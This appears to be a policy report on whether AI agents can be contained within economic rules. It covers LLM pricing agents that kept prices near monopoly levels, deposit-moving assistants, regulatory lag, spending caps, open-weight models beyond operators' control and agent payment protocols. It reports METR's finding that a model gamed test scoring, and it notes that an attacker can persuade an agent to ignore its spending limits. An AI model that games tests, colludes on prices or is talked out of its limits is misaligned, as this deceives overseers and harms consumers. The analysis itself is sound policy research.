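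For many offences, an investigator doesn't need to know how an agent makes decisions. In the front-running case, the pattern of trades and profits exposed the scheme, and the same pattern would be suspicious if a program had produced it. That knowledge matters most where an offence depends on intent or agreement. Brunnermeier's possible remedy is to base liability on outcomes and make the trader prove its innocence. This would make logs useful again, since they record outcomes well, but it would also punish some firms whose agents had done nothing wrong.

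Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked. Brunnermeier argues that this was safe because aspirin's effects were stable and a drug doesn't adapt to the people studying it. An agent's behaviour, however, can change with its instructions, its training or the way a company deploys it. A log should therefore record which version of the model was running and what instructions it had. Without those details, a year of harmless trades would be weak evidence of what the agent will do after its next update.

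## How fast AI agents exploit rules and how slowly rules change

An operator can update an AI agent overnight, but changing financial regulation often takes years. If agents also find gaps in rules faster than people do, a boundary that contained banks might not contain agents. Most of the evidence on agents' speed comes from simulated markets, while the evidence on how slowly rules change comes from financial history.

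### High prices without an agreement

Competition law mainly forbids companies to agree on prices. Two sellers that keep prices high without an agreement usually break no rule, even if their customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models reach this outcome on their own. Two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the rival was a program. The agents could communicate only through the prices they set.

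Fish and colleagues ran 21 simulations with each of two sets of instructions. One set told agents not to undermine profitability, and the other told them that a price below the competitor's usually brings more sales. The results were compared with the competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone, and the monopoly price, which maximizes the firms' combined profit. Prices ended above the competitive level under both sets of instructions. They were substantially higher when the instructions stressed profitability, and profits then came close to those of a monopoly. A manager could easily write the profitability instruction without intending to collude.

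Each agent also wrote notes for its next round. Of 88,419 sentences in these notes, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues reran the simulation from early rounds, replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices. Written reasoning influenced decisions here, so logs of it may be more useful than Brunnermeier's warnings suggest. But sentences about price wars were rare, and it isn't illegal to want to avoid one.

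The main runs used a model from 2023, but Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2. How a company sets up its agent may matter more than the model's age. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test in which both firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one takes every customer, so standard theory predicts prices close to cost. Agents that chose a price every round, after seeing the full history of both firms' prices, still kept prices high. Other agents received only a summary of how their own past prices had performed, and every 25 rounds they chose how often to charge each price. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level.

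A regulator therefore can't predict prices just by inspecting the model and its instructions. Mixing the two kinds of agent doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In some mixed markets, one agent kept its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost.

Language models also learn quickly enough for a company to use them. In Bichler and colleagues' simulations, older pricing programs that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price. If a shop changed its prices once an hour, the language models' 300 rounds would take 12.5 days, while 100,000 rounds would take more than 11 years. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the language models were reaching high prices and the older programs competitive ones, but they suggest that a regulator could have days rather than years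 to notice a problem.

High prices can arise without any agent leaving a sandbox, so insulation alone wouldn't prevent them. An operator could reduce the risk by deciding what pricing agents see, but might not want to if it earns a percentage of each sale.

Choosing a price is also a much narrower task than finding a legal loophole. An agent exploiting a gap in a tax code would have to read the law, design an arrangement and predict whether a court would accept it. A simulated market can't test that prediction, so the pricing results are weak evidence about how well agents would exploit legal loopholes.

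### Cheating on a test

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has evidence on agents that satisfy a rule's wording but not its purpose. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider these figures robust.

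How testers treat cheating matters for any rule based on test scores. If a law applied only to models with a time horizon above 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall inside or outside it depending on that choice. Banks exploited a similar gap between form and substance when they gave liquidity guarantees to their conduits.

Unlike a market participant, a model being tested usually loses nothing if the tester catches it cheating, so the expected penalty p in the threshold model is zero. METR's result therefore shows that a capable model can exploit a scoring rule, but not how often it would do so if its operator faced a large fine.

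### Agents as deposit brokers

A deposit broker places other people's money with banks, often wherever it earns the most interest. US law restricts which banks may accept these deposits, because the deposits leave quickly and weak banks can use them to attract insured money. A well-capitalised bank may accept them freely, an adequately capitalised one needs permission from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and a weaker one may not accept them. The FDIC has no direct power over the brokers. It hasn't needed that power so far, because banks can recognise the accounts brokers use.

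An AI assistant could do a broker's job without the bank knowing. Suppose a customer asks her assistant to earn as much interest as possible on her savings. It compares rates, opens an account at another bank and moves the money through the kind of data connection that budgeting apps use. Her old bank can see that an outside service requested the transfer, but not what software decided to make it. The law also exempts agents whose primary purpose is something other than placing deposits, which probably covers an assistant that also books flights and answers email. Her money stays in the banking system and behaves like a brokered deposit, but isn't counted as one.

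If a rival bank pays half a percentage point more, a saver with $10,000 gains $50 a year by moving. Many people wouldn't spend an evening on that, but an AI assistant could move the money at almost no cost. This lowers the fixed cost F, which lets small players cross a boundary. If a million of one bank's customers, each with $10,000, used such assistants, $10 billion could leave. In American Banker's *Do AI agents create disintermediation risk for banks?*, Daniela Hawkins, a partner at the consultancy Capco, similarly argues that regional banks have relied on customers being too busy to manage their savings.

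People can already empty a bank quickly. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew about $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, roughly a quarter of its deposits. They had asked for about $100 billion more by the time regulators closed it the next day. Most of the money belonged to young companies with balances far above the $250,000 insurance limit, and a small number of venture capital funds advised many of them to withdraw. Cipriani and colleagues, cited in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), used payments data to identify 22 banks with run-like outflows that month.

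Agents built on the same model could replace those shared advisers. If four models served equal parts of the market, one model's reaction to bad news might move a quarter of deposits at once. But *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that copies of one model don't always act alike. In its simulations, investors each decided whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Simple programs that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund was strong. They had learned from each past default that staying could pay nothing, whereas leaving always paid a little.

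In Anand and colleagues' experiments, language models never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund was neither clearly strong nor clearly weak, identical models with identical instructions disagreed about what the others would do, so some left and some stayed. They agreed much more often when each had slightly different private information about the fund. This is only partly reassuring, because real assistants would also have different information about their users and banks, and they might all decide to leave a bank in trouble.

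The danger to a healthy bank is less clear. Deposit insurance gives savers little reason to flee a weak bank, but agents might still move money out of a sound bank to earn higher interest. The bank could respond by raising its rate the same day or borrowing against its assets. It would earn less but needn't fail. Hidden deposit brokers therefore look more dangerous to a bank already in difficulty, since it has less money to pay higher rates and depositors have more reason to doubt it.

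### How long rules took to catch up

Regulators closed some important gaps only years after firms had begun to use them.

| Gap | In use from | Rule that addressed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capital charge for conduits' liquidity guarantees (US) | July 2004 | Capital for conduit assets on banks' balance sheets, January 2010 | 5½ years |
| Money market funds with a fixed share price (US) | 1971 | Floating price for institutional funds that lend to companies, October 2016 | 45 years |
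| Agentic AI in US banks | Before April 2026 | None, since the revised guidance on models excludes it | Still open |
| High-risk uses of AI (EU) | Before the AI Act of 2024 | Most duties due in August 2026, now delayed to December 2027 or later | More than 3 years after the Act |

The length of the delay depends on the starting date. Conduits existed long before 2004, and money market funds were small for years, so a regulator had little reason to act in 1971. Measured from the first serious damage, the delay was about two and a half years for conduits, whose funding collapsed in August 2007, and eight years for money market funds, which suffered a run in September 2008. Even those delays would give software agents a long time to exploit a gap.

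Regulators can also delay rules deliberately. On 17 April 2026 US bank regulators replaced model guidance that dated mainly from 2011. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) notes that the new version, SR 26-2, leaves out generative and agentic AI because they "are novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must instead apply their general risk management to these systems. This gives banks less specific guidance on agents, but detailed rules for the agents of 2026 might have been out of date by 2027.

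The EU's case is different because it had already passed its law. The AI Act places duties on companies that provide or use AI for sensitive purposes, such as deciding who gets a loan. A 2026 amendment postponed many of those duties by 16 months and others until August 2028, so the date a law passes is a poor measure of when a gap closes.

The financial cases in the table are also famous because the delays were costly. Regulators have acted much faster when they already had the powers they needed.

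### Limits that work before anyone reacts

During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. Prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. The exchange had installed this safeguard before the crash, so it worked without anyone having to understand what was happening.

US shares had no equivalent safeguard across all exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling shares, but other exchanges kept trading them. Five weeks later, the SEC approved trial rules that paused trading in a large company's shares on every exchange for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. The pauses could start 14 years before the Consolidated Audit Trail was complete because they only required exchanges the SEC already supervised to adopt a new rule.

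These pauses support the view that limits set in advance can compensate for slow regulators. Their success also depended on traders being unable to move to another exchange. The futures contract traded on only one exchange, and the later share pauses applied to every exchange.

A pause can cause the rush it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted all share trading for 15 minutes after the main index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day after it fell 7%. Trading stopped for the day twice in four days, and many observers thought investors were selling early to avoid being trapped. The regulator suspended the rule. AI agents that can calculate how close a market is to its limit might sell even sooner.

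A permanent limit avoids some of this because it is already in force when a panic starts. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) describes one for digital money issued by a central bank. Depositors worried about their bank might move all their savings into this money because they would see it as very safe, so some central banks are considering a cap on how much each person or company could hold.

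For agents, the simplest permanent limit is on spending. Suppose each agent can spend at most k dollars a day, n agents exploit a gap, and the operator needs d days to notice and close it. The most they can spend through the gap is

n × k × d

If 1,000 agents can each spend $10,000 a day and detection takes seven days, they could spend $70 million before anyone notices. Faster detection reduces that total, but a lower limit reduces it even when detection is slow. An owner who can start another 1,000 copies doubles the total, so the operator should apply the limit to each owner instead of each agent. One owner could then spend at most $70,000 in the same week, regardless of the number of copies.

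*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), suggested limits of this kind for financial firms, including human approval for transactions above a certain value and restrictions on agents' direct access to payment systems. It also warned that people might approve whatever an agent recommends, and suggested that firms look for signs of this.

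In the June draft, the FSB also advised firms to adapt their staff controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". It dropped this comparison from its final guidance on 15 October 2026, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. In the final version, the FSB instead warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. It asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

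Dropping the comparison with employees makes sense. A firm can train an employee, threaten to dismiss her and expect her to work at a human pace, but none of this applies to an agent in the same way. An employee's abilities also rarely change overnight, while the final guidance notes that agents can change when they gain new tools or instructions, as PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports. So a spending limit that suited an agent when the firm approved it may be too high a month later.

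The FSB's guidance isn't binding, and it covers only the agents that financial firms use themselves. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which CNA reported in June, 52% of respondents in finance were already using agents, though more than half of those were still running pilots. The recommended controls wouldn't apply to a customer's assistant that moves her savings from bank to bank, because it isn't the bank's agent.

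### What an operator can change in hours

An operator can change a spending limit as soon as it decides to, much as Valve stopped trade in new *Counter-Strike* keys with a software update. But the operator first has to notice the problem, and then make sure every agent follows the new rule.

A rule change can fail even inside one company. Guda and colleagues describe agents that checked the identities of people applying for a consumer credit product. The agents kept asking for checks that some customers no longer needed, because an outdated policy was still in the document store they consulted, until an internal audit found the error. If the old rule had been too lenient instead of too strict, it would have left a gap open after the company thought it had closed it.

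Operators can reduce this risk by testing new rules on simulated agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides an open-source environment in which agents for invented customers and businesses search for each other, negotiate and trade. The environment is partly meant for studying how vulnerable such agents are to manipulation. An operator could test a proposed spending limit there before applying it to real customers. The test would reveal only the ways around the limit that the simulated agents found, so a more capable model might still find another after the limit took effect.

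Whether an operator can close a gap itself depends on who causes the harm and who has power over them.

| Gap | Who could close it | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| One owner's agents spend too much | Marketplace or payment firm | New setting |
| Pricing agents see rivals' full price history | Marketplace that supplies the agents | New setting |
| US guidance on bank models omits agentic AI | Bank regulators | Revised guidance |
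| The FDIC can't regulate assistants that act as deposit brokers | Congress | New law |
| Sellers' agents keep prices high without an agreement | Legislatures in most countries | New law, or a broader reading of the old one |

The pricing problem appears in two rows because a setting can solve only part of it. A marketplace can limit what its own agents see, but a seller using an outside agent can collect rivals' prices from their public web pages. If competition law still required proof of an agreement, nobody could penalise that seller. A new law would have to define an unfairly high price without punishing a seller that charges more because its costs are higher.

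Bank regulators could act before Congress does by requiring banks to hold more cash and government debt against deposit accounts that customers have connected to outside software. This would help banks survive sudden withdrawals, but such assets earn little, so small banks might lend less to local businesses. The rule would also treat every connected account as risky, even if its owner used the connection only to track spending.

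Regulators could instead slow agents' transfers, which would give a bank time to raise money. The bank would need to know which transfers came from agents, so the companies that run the data connections would have to label them. Even then, an assistant could tell its user to move her savings herself in the bank's app. The delay would still stop assistants from moving money while their users were asleep. It would help much less in a panic like the one at Silicon Valley Bank, where depositors were already awake and trying to withdraw their money.

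## Open-weight models and shared protocols outside operators' reach

An operator's new spending limit applies only to agents that run on its systems. Agents built on open-weight models can run elsewhere, and shared protocols let them deal with agents on other companies' systems.

### Running a model without its developer

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates how little control a developer keeps over an open-weight model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, downloaded GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, from a public website and ran it on its own cloud servers. It sent nothing to Z.ai, the developer, so Z.ai had no log of the tests and could not slow or stop them.

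A cloud company can still close the account of someone who runs an open model on rented processors. If she runs it on her own hardware, only the marketplaces, merchants and payment firms she deals with can shut her agents out.

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but people who have the weights (the model's parameters) can often easily reverse that training, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Developers also can't recall a model after publishing its weights, because other people keep their copies, so earlier releases would remain in use even if every developer stopped publishing new ones.

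Open models have advantages too. A company that runs a model itself can test one exact version and keep using it, because nobody else can change or withdraw it, whereas the supplier of a closed model might update it overnight. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* recounts how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. It also notes that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far.

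### How far behind open models are

The lag between closed and open models is roughly how long a new ability is available only on systems that a developer can monitor. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the open model with the highest score on an index that combines many tests. It then found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and averaged the gaps between the two dates. The average would be six months if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

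A more recent open model came closer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open model, but 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so a model's lag is smallest on the day of its release.

AISI looked only at hacking skills. In July 2026 it compared GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks, allowing five attempts at each. It also had the models attack simulated company networks without help, including one attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6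 to 10 months.

Most other estimates of the lag are longer. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a CAISI test from April 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers GLM-5.3, a later version of Z.ai's model.

| Source | Open model | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
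| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best US open model | General | 177 days on 3 December 2026 |

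The shorter estimates may be too low, because open models tend to fall further behind closed ones on tests that their developers can't see. On a public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private testers often use outside companies to host open models, and poor hosting could exaggerate the gap. CAISI hosted GLM-5.2 itself, so outside hosting can't explain its result. Closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

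An average also hides large differences between tasks. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. But its predecessor, Kimi K3, was significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

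A lag of a few months hardly matters for a lot of ordinary trade, since last year's model can compare hotel prices well. It matters more in bargaining. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. A principal who switches to an open model to avoid a rule may therefore get slightly worse prices, which adds to the running cost c in the threshold model.

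Older abilities can also do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### What it takes to run one

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The memory a model needs for its parameters, in bytes, is

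number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At 8 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia B300 processor has 288 gigabytes, so the parameters alone take up ten of them. Servers usually hold eight, so the owner would need two servers, which would also leave space for the text the model is working on. Compressing the parameters to 4 bits halves the requirement to 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one server, though the model may make more mistakes.

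At an assumed rental price of $5 an hour per processor, two servers cost $80 an hour, or about $700,000 a year. Most individuals could not afford that, but a medium-sized company or a criminal group easily could. The two servers would draw roughly 30 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply, so inspectors looking for large data centres would not notice them.

Most users don't need their own server, because many companies host open models and charge for each token, or word fragment, that the model reads or writes. At the developers' listed prices, AISI estimated that a network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the same rates, an agent using a million tokens a day would cost 46 cents a day with GLM-5.2 and about one cent with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

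Restricting access by controlling computing is therefore harder for open models. The developer of a closed model can refuse a customer everywhere at once, whereas every company hosting an open model has to refuse separately, and a customer who owns 16 processors doesn't need a host. Smaller models are even harder to control because they need less hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

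### One task, three companies

Agents often connect through two shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to one another. Tomašev and colleagues describe a financial report that one agent coordinates while others find company filings, extract the figures and run calculations. Suppose an investor wants such a report on a furniture chain, and three companies supply the agents.

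1. Company A's assistant reads the "agent card" of company B's research agent. This is a short file that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
2. The assistant asks B's agent for the chain's latest accounts through A2A. B's agent opens a task with an identifying number and reports its progress.
3. B's agent connects to a filings database through MCP. It asks which tools the database offers, picks the search tool and gets the documents back.
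4. B's agent extracts revenue and profit and returns them to the assistant, which completes the task.
5. The assistant sends the figures to company C's agent as a new A2A task. C's agent runs a forecasting program through MCP and returns the forecast.
6. The assistant writes the report for the investor.

| Company | What its records contain | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A | The investor's request and all messages to and from B and C | How B and C produced their answers, and on which models |
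| B | The request for accounts and its own database search | The investor, her purpose and C's forecast |
| C | The figures and its own calculation | Where the figures came from and who wanted the forecast |
| Filings database | B's search | Everything that happened afterwards |

Company A sees most of the task because its assistant coordinates the others. That helps containment if A is a large operator that keeps logs. But a fraudster could run the coordinating agent on an open-weight model on his own computer. The agent could ask B for the names of the chain's suppliers and C for a payment reminder, then add the fraudster's bank details to the reminder and send it to the chain. B and C would each have a record of an ordinary request, and only the fraudster would have a record of the whole task.

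B and C could detect the fraud by combining their logs. But the two A2A tasks have different IDs, so the companies would first have to work out that the same agent sent both. They would also need a common log format. A regulator imposed one on exchanges and brokers for the Consolidated Audit Trail, but B and C have no regulator to do this for them.

### Who controls the protocols

In June 2025, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software projects. More than 100 companies had said they supported the protocol by then. That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the foundation's new Agentic AI Foundation. At the time, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and 97 million downloads a month of the main software kits. These numbers suggest wide interest but are a poor measure of use, since a company can support a protocol without running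 any agents and automated testing systems can download the same kit many times a day.

The foundation can change the text of a protocol, but it can't disconnect anyone, because agents send messages directly to one another. It could add a field for a verified owner, and large companies could then refuse requests without it. Agents outside those companies could keep using the old version among themselves.

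The protocols also make it easier to move between platforms. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) points out that an agent using MCP can switch tool suppliers without changing its code. Open weights similarly make it easier to change hosts. If a host cuts off an agent that runs on GLM-5.2, the agent's owner can start the same model at another host within minutes, and the agent will behave much as before. An owner who loses access to a closed model has to switch to a different model, which may handle the same instructions differently.

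A business can't move as fast as its software, because a seller's agent that loses its place on a marketplace also loses its customer reviews, its order history and perhaps money that the marketplace is holding. "Instant movement" describes a new buyer or a fraudster better than an established seller. Letting sellers take their reviews to other platforms would help competition, but it would also make it easier for them to leave.

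### A bank without a licence

No authority can stop an open model from operating by withdrawing permission, as it could with a licensed bank. But an agent running on an open model still needs a computer, someone to trade with and a way to pay, just as an unlicensed bank would still need depositors, borrowers and an account somewhere to make payments. Conduits depended similarly on the banks that guaranteed them.

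An agent depends less on its suppliers than a shadow-banking conduit did. The conduit constantly needed new funding, whereas someone who has downloaded a model and bought a server needs little more than electricity and an internet connection to keep an agent running. Customers and payments are therefore better places to apply pressure than the model itself.

### Banning trade with unregistered agents

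The identity rules in the December design can't bind agents that stay outside the market. Rajagopalan's proposal would allow providers to refuse unregistered agents. A law could go further and forbid people and companies from dealing with them.

A ban would penalise merchants and platforms, which the authorities can find even when they can't trace the agent's owner. An unregistered agent would lose most of its lawful customers and suppliers, so staying unregistered would be much less profitable.

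The main difficulty is that a merchant often can't tell whether an agent placed an order, because an agent can use a website through an ordinary browser. Suppose a merchant earns $5 on an order and the authorities detect one illegal sale in a thousand. The fine for each detected sale would have to exceed $5,000 to make illegal sales unprofitable, which would be harsh for a small shop that made an honest mistake. A fairer law would exempt merchants that ran a standard check, but then an agent would only have to pass the check, for example by paying a person to place the order.

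Intermediaries could also undermine the ban. In the furniture example, company C could be registered and still hire an unregistered agent to make the forecast, and neither the investor nor company A could tell. The ban would have to apply to everyone in the chain, much as Parrinello wants banks to report accounts that clients hold through funds and trust companies.

A ban would also affect harmless users. A student who runs an open model at home to find cheap train tickets would need to register it or stop using it. Registration that took five minutes and cost nothing would be a small burden, but such a system would also be easy to deceive. A sensible compromise would be to require registration only from owners whose agents together trade more than a certain value.

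Such a ban seems worthwhile for large transactions, where merchants already have reason to check who is paying. For small purchases, its costs would probably exceed its benefits, at least until merchants have a cheap and reliable way to recognise agents.

### Agents independent of any human

Xu proposes the opposite of registration, in which an agent creates its own identity from a pair of cryptographic keys, without a government's approval or a human sponsor. It keeps its earnings in its own digital wallet and uses them to rent processors from owners who list their hardware on a blockchain. Xu argues that people couldn't supervise millions of agents by hand, and that a fine or a prison sentence wouldn't deter a program. An agent that cheated would instead lose its reputation, a public score based on its past work.

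Losing its reputation is a weak penalty for an agent that can get a new identity for free. An agent whose good record is worth $1,000 in future profit gains by stealing $5,000 and starting again under new keys. Other agents could protect themselves by trusting newcomers only with small jobs, but that would also hold back honest newcomers. The smart contracts in Xu's design would prevent some thefts, but they work well only when a program can check the result, as it can for a calculation but not for legal advice.

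Xu's agents would also be less independent than they sound. Whoever owns the processors has to pay for electricity and rent in ordinary money, which creates another exit point. The owner is a person or company in some country, whose hardware a court can seize. Xu also acknowledges that machines have no motives of their own and that someone must give them goals, so a human is involved at the start even if nobody can find that person later.

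The proposal describes a possible future. According to Xu, today's agents still depend on a human who holds the bank account, legal identity or keys. If that changed, the registration ban would matter more because there would be fewer other people to hold responsible.

### How much trade already runs outside

Nobody knows how much economic activity already runs on open models outside the large operators. Benchmarks measure what a model can do in a test, and download counts miss every copy that people make afterwards. A hosting company can count the tokens it processes, but a million tokens could have been used for a student's homework or for negotiating a large contract. Its figures also leave out models run on private servers.

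Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If they are right, most valuable use of open models is recent, and even year-old usage figures would be of little help.

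Total use of open models would also be a poor measure of uncontained trade. A licensed bank that runs Mistral Large 4 on its own servers is beyond Mistral's control but still has to obey its regulator. An agent on a closed model may trade in a market with no safety rules, while the model's developer sees only a stream of requests.

Researchers could get a better estimate by asking a sample of merchants to record which orders came from agents, who owned each agent and where it ran. But many merchants currently can't even tell which orders came from agents.

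## Payment data and identity checks at the exits to human money

Some agent payments do leave a public record. x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for a web page or a database query with a digital token, and each payment appears on a blockchain. Almost all of these payments use USDC, a stablecoin that its issuer, Circle, promises to redeem for one dollar. Tomašev and colleagues considered a separate currency for agents a way to partly insulate the agent economy from the human one. USDC doesn't provide that insulation, because Circle backs every token with cash or short-term government debt. The exits to human money are wherever someone exchanges USDC for bank money or accepts it for ordinary goods.

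### One payment, step by step

A research agent that wants the text of a web page can buy it from Firecrawl, a company that copies web pages for other software. Firecrawl charges one cent a query through x402, according to a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. The agent doesn't need an account with Firecrawl, only a wallet, which is software that holds the secret key to the agent's tokens.

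| Step | What happens | Identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent asks the seller's server for the page | None |
| Price | The server answers with the web's "Payment Required" code, 402, and gives the price, the token and the address to pay | None |
| Signed authorization | The wallet signs permission for one transfer of that amount to that address | The signature proves control of the key, not who holds it |
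| Verification | A settlement service checks the authorization | None required |
| Settlement | The service submits the authorization to the blockchain, and the USDC program moves the money | The program rejects addresses that Circle has blocked |
| Delivery | The server sends the page and a receipt | None |

Verification moves no money, according to Fireblocks' *x402 protocol reference*. In the version that RaidGuild's *How x402 Works* documents, verification checks the recipient, amount, time window, balance and signature. In a one-cent example from the Avalanche blockchain's documentation, the service has 65 seconds before the authorization expires. The seller can also submit the authorization without a settlement service.

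Some sellers get the order of the steps wrong. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug report about software that did the paid work after verification but never collected the money.

Financial firms normally run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, only before the first step or after the last. Exchanges check the person who buys the USDC and the seller who later converts it to bank money, but they don't need to know what the agent bought.

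### Payments that carry a mandate

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds evidence of what the user wanted. The user signs a mandate that sets price limits and other conditions, and it accompanies the payment. If she allows $120 for running shoes and her agent orders a $400 pair, the payment processor can see the mismatch and refuse. Anchorage Digital's *Who Banks the Agents?* describes similar limits in card schemes. Visa lets customers attach conditions to the card credential an agent uses, and Mastercard ties each credential to a particular agent, merchant and set of permissions.

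When a customer pays by card, a bank has already identified them and can decline the payment or reverse it later, whereas an x402 payment is final. Anchorage Digital, a US crypto bank that sells accounts for agents, argues that an attacker can persuade an agent to ignore a spending limit in its instructions, but the agent can't exceed a limit that the bank enforces on the account. The argument is sound, though a limit in the wallet's own program can also work if the agent can't change it.

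A mandate catches an agent that disobeys its user, but it doesn't stop a fraudster whose agent does what he asked. It identifies the fraudster only if somebody has checked who holds the key that signed the mandate.

Cards are also too expensive for most of these purchases. Harvey reports in *Who Pays the Agent?* that 76% of x402 payments were smaller than the fixed card fee of about 30 cents. AP2 can run on cards or blockchains, so a mandate could in principle accompany a one-cent payment. But in early 2026, *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce by Mao, Wang and colleagues, still described AP2 as a research proposal with no widely adopted implementation.

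### Why the published volumes differ

Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) notes that by June 2026 four payment standards for agents had appeared within a year. Only x402 has a fully public payment record, but analysts still disagree about how much money moves through it. According to ForkLog's *Bloomberg’s AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold*, Bloomberg took a figure of $24 million for 5 February to 7 March 2026 from the protocol's website, x402.org. The data company Allium counted about $3 million for the same period.

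The totals for longer periods come from both companies and academics. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* summarises a study that Visa commissioned with the data firm Artemis. For *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) used the tracing tools of his employer, TRM Labs. In the most detailed study, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base, a blockchain launched by the US crypto exchange Coinbase.

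| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value | Average | Artificial trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | About a year | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents | No filter mentioned |
| Hodge | Three blockchains, since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents | Included |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents | Included |
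| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents | Removed where identified |
| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | $639,000 | 5.5 cents | Included |

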